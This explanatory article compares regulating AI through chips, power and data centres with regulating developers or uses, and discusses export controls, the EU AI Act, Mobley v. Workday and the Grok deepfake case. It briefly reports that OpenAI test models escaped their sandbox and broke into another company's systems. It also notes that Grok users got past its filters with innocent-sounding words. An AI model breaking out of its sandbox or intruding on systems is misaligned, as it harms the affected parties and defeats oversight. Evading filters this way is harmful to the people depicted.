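# Regulating AI through chips, power and data centres compared with regulating its uses

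## The layers at which AI can be regulated

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several layers, from chip manufacturing to the use of the finished product. Laws at the infrastructure layer apply to chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity they draw and the cloud services that rent them out. Laws at the model layer put duties on the company that trains, tests and releases a model. Laws at the deployment layer apply once somebody uses the model in a product, a service or a decision about a person.

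Older technologies offer precedents for both ends of this range. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, noted in 2023 that most countries regulate cars largely at the point of use, while restrictions on nuclear reactors and chemical agents also cover their components. One argument for starting with components is that inspectors can count chips, whereas people can copy data and algorithms with almost no effort. How well this works depends on how many chips it takes to make a model, how many it takes to run one, and who has them.

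### The basic terms

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. *Training* is the computation that sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model, as when a user types a question and chips use the weights to calculate an answer.

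Both consist of vast amounts of simple arithmetic. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single operation on a number, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip. *Compute* is the general word for computing power.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that recent frontier training runs took around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. A chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, a trillionth as much.

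An *AI chip* is a high-end data-centre processor designed for training and running models. Older or general-purpose chips can do the same arithmetic, but at tens to thousands of times the cost, according to a Georgetown University report quoted by AI Safety Fundamentals. A rule on AI chips can therefore leave out laptops and phones. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit numbers. This measure is rough because real performance depends on the task.

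An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it questions over the internet.

### From chip factory to user

| Step | Who controls it | Kind of law that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Chip designers, chip factories, makers of factory equipment | Export controls on chips and on the machines that make them |
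| Data centre and power supply | Site owner, electricity utility, local authorities | Building and pollution permits, grid-connection rules, moratoria |
| Cloud rental | Cloud provider | Know-your-customer checks, licences to serve certain customers |
| Training | Developer | Duties to notify, test and keep records |
| Release | Developer, until it publishes the weights | Safety duties before release, conditions on publication |
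| Use | The business, public body or person using the model | Consumer, discrimination, product-safety and liability law, and AI rules for particular uses |

Claude is a useful example because few of these steps are controlled by the same company. One data centre Anthropic uses is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where the chips come from Nvidia. Nvidia has about 70 percent of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), though Google, Amazon and others now design their own chips.

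Designing chips and making them are separate businesses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The market for assembly and packaging, which follows manufacturing, is less concentrated, and China has a significant minority share.

So few companies matter in chip production that a handful of governments can set terms for everyone else. In 2022 the United States restricted chip sales to China and also claimed authority over some foreign firms because they relied on American software, equipment or staff. The Netherlands and Japan later imposed related controls. These controls reach far across borders, but they apply to goods, so a customs officer can hold a shipment of chips without knowing what model the buyer means to train.

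Data centres are subject to local law. SpaceXAI, which owns the chips at Colossus 2, installed gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly, possibly because approval would come faster there (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Turbine permits concern air quality and land, and they would apply in much the same way if the building held no AI chips.

Most developers of leading models rent their computing hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Duties on chip owners will therefore often apply to different firms than duties on model developers.

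A data-centre operator can cut off customers who rent its chips, but it has limited knowledge of what they do with them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what an operator can normally observe: how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. This may be enough to guess whether the customer is training a model or serving one, because serving needs constant traffic with users, while training mostly reads data stored on site. It is not enough to identify the model or its purpose.

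During training, the developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the length of the run. Outsiders have historically known little about this stage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that before 2023 the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. A legal duty to notify or test has to fall on the developer, because nobody else has the information.

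A developer can lose control of a model when it releases it. As long as Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers it controls, it can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these powers, because copies spread and deleting the original file does not affect them. Regulators can attach conditions to the decision to publish, but after that they have to deal with users one at a time.

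Suppose, finally, that a bank builds Claude into a tool for screening loan applications. The bank decides what the tool is for, which records it sees and whether a human checks the result. Lending and discrimination law applies to those decisions whether the bank uses Claude, an open-weight model or a spreadsheet. Heim and colleagues observe that regulation typically penalises bad behaviour after it has happened, and they think this approach is likely to be right for many harms from AI misuse.

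### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days, if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = about 40 megawatts

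The starting figure is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 FLOP.

Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but that relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without it, the top speed is half that, about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14). Chips in a large cluster also spend time waiting for data from one another, so the assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 is 40 percent of the top speed. At 30 percent, the same run would need 39,000 chips.

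An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, networking and storage, then by 1.14 for cooling and other building loads. The result is 1.45 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 used here. A later Epoch AI calculation, based on newer Nvidia systems and a less efficient building, uses a combined multiplier of 2.44, which would raise the total to 49 megawatts. Roughly 40 megawatts is therefore a fair estimate, perhaps a little low, for H100s running at full power.

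The chip makes a bigger difference than any of this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives power and computing capacity for individual sites. Dividing one by the other implies that 29,000 H100-equivalents would draw, before cooling, about 13 megawatts at Google's Fort Wayne site, 24 at Colossus 2 and 61 at Huawei's Horinger site in China. The site figures are estimates, and 8-bit performance is an imperfect way to compare chips, but rounding cannot explain a nearly fivefold spread. A regulator therefore cannot work out a building's computing capacity from its electricity use without knowing what hardware it contains.

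Time matters too. A developer prepared to wait 300 days could do the run with fewer than 10,000 H100s and under 14 megawatts.

Forty megawatts is small by the standards of late 2026. Colossus 2 has about 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. If all of that equipment could work on one job at the efficiency assumed above, it would finish the run in two days. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites of about 100 megawatts or more, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A run of 10^26 FLOP could therefore take place at a site too small for Epoch AI to list.

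However, Ostrovsky reports that experiments, dead ends and unreleased models use many times as much compute as the final training run. For the three companies with available estimates (OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), the final run used less than a quarter of research and development compute. A company that can produce a frontier model from scratch is therefore a much larger and more visible operation than the final run alone.

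Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory between them. It draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 11 at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used above, which is what nine average American homes use. Whether a model fits on the server depends on memory. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model of 500 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the working data that builds up during a conversation. One copy of such a model therefore needs eight chips, while training took 29,000, about 3,600 times as many.

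The biggest models probably do not fit on one of these servers. Developers rarely publish sizes, but a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that the largest models of 2026 have between 6 and 10 trillion parameters. If that is right, one copy would fill ten to sixteen of these servers, or one of Nvidia's newer racks, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes as holding 72 chips and drawing over 100 kilowatts. The ratio, now between a building and a rack, then drops to a few hundred to one.

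Serving the public still takes a lot of compute, because a popular product runs many copies at once. At 10^14 FLOP a reply, a trillion replies use as much compute as the training run did, and a billion people sending three messages a day would reach that total in eleven months. Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90 percent of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which trains models as well as serving them, split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

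Rules about large clusters can apply to frontier training and mass-market services, but they will not affect someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs a single copy.

### Laws that mix layers

Few laws involve only one layer. American export controls restrict hardware, partly to limit the models that Chinese developers can train. The European Union's AI Act works at the model layer, where it puts extra duties on developers of some general-purpose models. It selects those models by whether their training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a measure of the computation done by chips.

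President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, combined several such measures. Developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A know-your-customer provision covered foreign customers who rented enough cloud compute for a training run above the same threshold.

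The reporting thresholds for training runs and clusters did not quite match. A cluster had to be reported if it could perform 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre, which would take about 100,000 H100s at their top 16-bit speed. The 29,000 chips in the worked example fall well short of that. Anyone using those chips to train a model just over the 10^26-operation threshold would have had to report the run, but the data centre's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

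## Deciding at which layer to regulate

Most proposals for AI law would govern AI through the computing power it needs, regulate what people do with it, or put duties on the few companies that build the most capable systems. Governments can combine these approaches, but regulators need different information for each, and each misses different harms.

### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, makes the fullest case for regulating at the infrastructure layer. Unlike data and algorithms, compute comes from physical machines, and the paper argues that four properties of these machines help regulators. Each property depends on a condition that may not last.

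Compute is *detectable* because large AI clusters need permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph their sites. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, for example, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023.

Detection gets harder if frontier training moves away from a few big sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP can already fit in about 40 megawatts, and developers may learn to split one run across many smaller data centres. Finding a large data centre does not show whether it holds AI chips, because most hold general-purpose hardware. An owner could also hide AI chips underground or inside another industrial plant, though probably at much higher cost.

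Chips are also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, and while one customer is using its capacity nobody else can. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But denying people chips only works if they need those chips, and running a downloaded open-weight model takes very few.

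*Quantifiability* means a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Researchers' talent is much harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do about it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that rules aimed at the most compute-intensive models automatically exempt smaller developers, because those models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

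A count of chips or operations is useful only if it tracks what models can do. The evidence that it does is scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers acted on this finding, and the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. However, scaling laws predict average error better than they predict particular abilities, which can appear suddenly. Caputo (2025) also sees increasing evidence that progress through ever-larger pretraining is ending, which would weaken any rule that uses pretraining compute to forecast a model's abilities.

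The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*. New suppliers are slow to appear because the machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Concentration can still decline, however. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90 percent, while Tom's Hardware put its share of AI chips at about 70 percent in May 2026. The two figures cover slightly different markets, and most of Nvidia's rivals also use TSMC's factories, so concentration has probably changed less in manufacturing than in design. Export controls also give countries that cannot buy chips more reason to build a separate supply chain.

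According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties would strengthen three powers of government:

- Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large customers, or keep an international register of chips.
- Allocation is influencing who gets compute and for what. A government could subsidise research on defences against misuse, or build up a reserve of compute and release it faster or slower to affect the pace of progress.
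- Enforcement is stopping or punishing violations. One speculative idea is to require several parties to approve a risky training run, much as nuclear weapons have locks that need outside authorisation.

The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise the paper in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they note that several authors worked at OpenAI and call suspicion of industry bias healthy. They also warn that the same powers could be used for surveillance and to entrench authoritarian governments.

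### Why rules on use may not be enough

These properties make compute controls feasible, but governments may not need them, since rules on products and their use are enough for most industries. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to be part of any system for regulating frontier AI, but give two reasons why the rules would not protect people from the most severe risks.

One problem with regulating uses is that regulators cannot reliably find every deployment. Anyone can run an open-weight model without regulators knowing, and hackers or insiders could steal the weights of closed models. The thieves might be criminals or hostile states, who are hard to monitor and care less about fines.

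The other reason is that harm can spread far beyond the place where someone uses the model. Rules limited to sensitive settings, such as power grids, or to products with millions of users would not catch one person who uses a model in private to design a pathogen and then shares the design. Models can also cause harm before any customer has them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into another company's systems, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that California's new law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

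Both reasons support regulating development, but neither shows that chips are the right place to do it. The argument for using compute is that a government has to find developers before it can regulate them, and compute is the easiest of their inputs to track. That argument is much weaker if the government already knows who the developers are.

Sastry and colleagues would also reserve compute controls for harms that justify acting in advance, such as catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A biased loan decision does not meet that standard, because a court can order the bank to compensate the applicant.

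### The comparison with uranium

The paper compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants process the powder into reactor fuel or, at higher enrichment, material for bombs. In AI, factories make chips, and data centres use them to produce models of varying ability. The comparison is inexact because chips, like centrifuges, do the processing and are not the material being processed. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant.

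Much of nuclear control consists of keeping records of who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how its owners use and dispose of it. Inspectors do this with the help of serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. Sastry and colleagues think a similar system could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. The chip supply chain is in one respect easier to control, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters monitor has between 6 and 59. Sastry and colleagues also partly credit nuclear controls for the absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, but acknowledge that North Korea got the bomb partly through smuggling networks.

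The authors themselves identify several places where the comparison breaks down:

- Uranium is radioactive, which helps border officials detect it and lets inspectors check what they have found. Chips give off no such signal.
- Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow set of uses. A capable model has a great many.
- Someone who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training, along with the thousands of chips it took.
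- Nuclear controls developed over decades, often after a crisis, and left a patchwork of rules.

The point about weights does the most damage. It limits chip controls to models that nobody has yet published or stolen.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, because the main techniques are public and rival states can match frontier models within months. This claim is too strong for training, since companies still need large numbers of chips that few factories can make, but it is much closer to the truth for finished models.

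The two sides agree more than the dispute over uranium suggests. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may only delay people from gaining an ability, not prevent it, and that society should use the delay to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan think the delay is a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. The value of the delay therefore depends largely on what defenders can do with it. A software company could fix a newly discovered flaw within a few months, but replacing old computers in every hospital or building a national system to screen orders of synthetic DNA would probably take longer.

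### The case for regulating uses

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative starts from the observation that whether an ability is harmful depends on context. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks targets, has a model write a persuasive message to each one and then exploits the compromised accounts. A marketing department might ask for much the same email. The model receives only the request, so a safeguard strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the marketers.

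Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong at the point of attack. Against phishing, for example, email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, and employers can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

Fake product reviews raise the same problem. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out that the US Federal Trade Commission does not pursue model developers over them. A model has no obvious way to tell a real customer who wants help writing a review from a spammer. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard points out that the developer of a web browser or word processor cannot guarantee harmless use either. He warns that if the law holds developers liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams will be able to offer general-purpose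 tools.

The argument from context is stronger against chip controls than against rules on models. A model's developer can read the request, while a chip's owner normally sees only how heavily the chip is being used. Compute controls therefore limit how much computation people can do, without singling out harmful computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous biology model of that size would also catch many harmless models. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say other policies have to deal with small specialised models.

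The burden on harmless users also falls on defenders. Google has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions would take such tools away from defenders while determined attackers trained their own models. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to encryption software, which the US government once restricted through export controls, even opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to show the harm in trying to contain a useful technology at all, while Sastry and colleagues conclude from it that governments cannot contain algorithms and should focus on hardware.

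Supporters of use-based rules add that much of the law they need already exists. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patient data. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI to a hammer, since the law punishes an attacker whatever the weapon and has no special rules for making hammers. a16z invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. The comparison also fits some harms better than others, because an AI system, unlike a hammer, could break into a company's computers while its developer is still testing it.

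Self-driving cars are an example of use-based regulation working. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They also describe a failure in social media, where regulators have been slow to act on the many harms that critics blame on recommendation algorithms. This is partly because it is extremely hard to prove that a particular algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas investigators of a car crash usually know which car was involved.

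Another weakness is that a system can misbehave before any customer has the chance to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. That is plausible for a business choosing software, but the July 2026 incident happened during a developer's own testing.

The journalist Derek Thompson objects that developers do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do, so governments may have to block some releases. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that years ago automated tools were already far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them part of routine testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that similar transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down leading websites. Their case is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same tools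 to find and repair flaws. On biological weapons, they argue instead that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which governments can control directly.

Many of their recommendations are for what they call resilience, rather than regulation of AI use. These include rewards for reporting security flaws, screening of DNA orders and help for poorly defended schools and hospitals. Resilience requires many agencies and organisations to spend money and coordinate, and they concede the US federal government is not good at this.

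Use-based laws can also burden harmless people. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and all but small businesses using AI in decisions that materially affect matters such as jobs, loans or insurance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

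Regulators at the model and deployment layers both have to make predictions. Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can test a model in advance for every task, tool and setting it will be used with, and that the law should cover consequential activities, as it already does with driving and medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that a legislature writing rules for uses must also guess which uses will matter. Regulators can reduce the guesswork by starting from a harm that people already understand. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends looking at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use, including the parts that don't involve AI.

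People who see AI as a normal technology can still support regulating its infrastructure. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market and proposes rules like those once applied to railways, such as a duty not to discriminate between customers. These rules are meant to protect competition, so the case for them does not depend on whether any model is dangerous.

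### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply frontier AI law to large developers. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

They prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on training compute because the link between training compute and ability has weakened. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on hard problems when it used more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a proposed California law. Training compute is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether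 to count failed runs and the computation used to generate training data.

Their main argument for regulating companies is that some dangers do not come from any single model. Spies could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the systems meant to keep models under control. A developer might also have one model that acts independently but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

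Medicine and banking offer two precedents for regulating AI. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because what a company does after making a drug rarely makes it more dangerous. They supervise banks continuously as organisations, since a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and face new attacks after release.

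Regulating a developer as a whole avoids having to define what counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on the abilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in all its systems, and notify the government before any major decision likely to increase them. The duties could range from publishing such information to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Lawmakers could also combine approaches, using a training run of 10^26 operations to identify a company and then regulating all its conduct.

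Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They concede that they have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that publicly available models are only months behind the frontier, that problem is already close. An American law regulating companies would also have little effect on a foreign developer with no business in the United States, whereas export controls can at least affect its supply of chips.

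Lawfare, which covers national-security law, reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks and points to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers, as a model.

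### Six criteria for comparing regimes

| Criterion | Compute controls | Use-based rules | Rules for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties to watch | A few chip suppliers, and the owners and renters of large clusters | Potentially every organisation that uses AI | About five to ten firms in the United States |
| Evidence needed | Chip counts, locations, power and customer records | Proof of what a user did and what harm it caused | Company accounts, internal records and test results |
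| Moment of intervention | Before or during training, or by cutting off service later | Before a sensitive use, or after harm | At any time, including during internal use |
| Harms reached | Those that require a lot of compute | Those with an identifiable user | Those that arise from a leading developer's work |
| Burden on the harmless | Falls on legitimate chip buyers and cloud customers | Can fall on ordinary businesses doing routine work | Spares start-ups but covers a large firm's harmless projects |
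| Durability | Weakens as a given ability needs less compute | Can outlast the technology if it targets conduct | Spending limits age slowly, but smaller firms may catch up |

Regulating fewer parties makes inspection cheaper but each failure more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor call controls on access brittle because a single leak of model weights can defeat them. A comparison of layers should therefore include which controls still work after one party cheats or makes a mistake.

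A regulatory regime should rely on evidence its regulator can get. Customs officers inspecting a shipment of chips, for example, cannot tell whether a model discriminates against borrowers. A consumer agency can investigate the borrowers' complaints, but it would have no reason to visit a training cluster.

Acting early prevents harm that no compensation could repair, but it restricts people based on a forecast. A regulator that waits has better evidence, which is an advantage only if the victims can still recover. A country may therefore reasonably intervene later for loan decisions than for pathogen design.

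A regime can be worth having even if it will not last, as long as lawmakers plan for its decline. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, in case they have become too loose or too strict.

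## Enforcing rules on models and their uses

To enforce a rule on the use of AI, a regulator has to define the use, find whoever is responsible for it, get evidence, prove a breach and impose a remedy. The European Union's AI Act covers all five steps in one law, although the EU has postponed much of it. Elsewhere, regulators and victims have mostly relied on discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and online safety laws that were not written with AI in mind.

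### How the EU AI Act works

Under the Act, the rules for an AI tool depend on its purpose. The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring (treating people badly because of a rating of their general behaviour) and, with narrow exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including hiring, marking exams and judging whether someone is creditworthy. The tool the bank builds with Claude to screen loan applications is therefore high-risk, but a chatbot that tells customers the bank's opening hours is not.

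The Act divides responsibility between *providers*, who develop a system and put their name on it, and *deployers*, who use it. A bank that buys a finished screening tool is only a deployer, but one that builds its own tool on Claude is both provider and deployer. Anthropic has separate duties as the provider of the underlying model.

Much of the evidence needed to enforce the rules has to exist before anything goes wrong. A provider must write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs. A deployer must store the logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee the system. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November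 2026. These deployers will have to send their results to the national regulator.

This makes a breach easier to prove. If the bank kept no logs, or nobody had the authority to overrule the tool, the regulator could act without showing that the bank had treated any applicant unfairly. It could order the bank to fix or withdraw the tool and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7 percent.

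However, nobody can enforce the high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. EU negotiators wanted technical standards and other guidance to be ready first, according to *AI Act*, which PubAffairs Bruxelles published when they reached a deal.

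| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, most emotion recognition at work and other practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties to tell people they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
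| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

National governments, which will do most of the enforcement for high-risk uses, were not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

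### A hiring tool: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, sued Workday in 2023 over its personnel software, which many large employers use to screen applications. He alleges that Workday discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

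American law has long banned discrimination in hiring by race, age or disability, so Mobley did not need a law about AI. It was harder to establish who was responsible, because Workday would not have been his employer. The company says its tools do not make hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that a company can be the employers' agent if they delegate screening to it. Without that ruling, Mobley might have had to sue each employer separately over the same software.

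In June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Her reason was that Workday had allegedly broken the law from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people indirectly, by using signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

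Workday says its software looks only at qualifications and that the company tests it for harm to protected groups. To show otherwise, the plaintiffs will need records of who applied and who passed the screening, and probably statistics comparing the groups. Rejected applicants do not have this information, and they may not know that software rejected them. Experts give this as one reason there are so few such lawsuits, even though surveys find that more than 80 percent of American employers use AI tools in hiring.

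More than three years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. The rulings so far determine whom applicants can sue and for what. They may make other suppliers more careful, but they have not required Workday to change its product. The EU's duties for high-risk systems would make evidence easier to obtain. From December 2027, an employer in the EU will have to tell applicants when it uses such a system to help make decisions about them, and there should be logs for a regulator to inspect.

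### Sexual images made without consent: Grok

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, introduced a button that let users of the social network X edit any picture posted there, including other people's. Within days users were turning photographs into sexual images of the people in them. Some got past Grok's filters with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

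Regulators in several countries responded, each under a different law.

**Canada** finished first. Its privacy commissioner opened a case on 15 January 2026 under PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, and published his findings on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). He found that a fake image of an identifiable person counts as that person's personal information, so the companies needed express consent to create it, and that they had no process for getting it.

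X and xAI argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He also criticised their risk assessments. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might generate them at once.

Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to outside audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner could not force them to do more, because Canadian law gives him no power to issue orders or fines. His office used the case to argue for both powers in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

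**Britain** has much stronger penalties but has moved more slowly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

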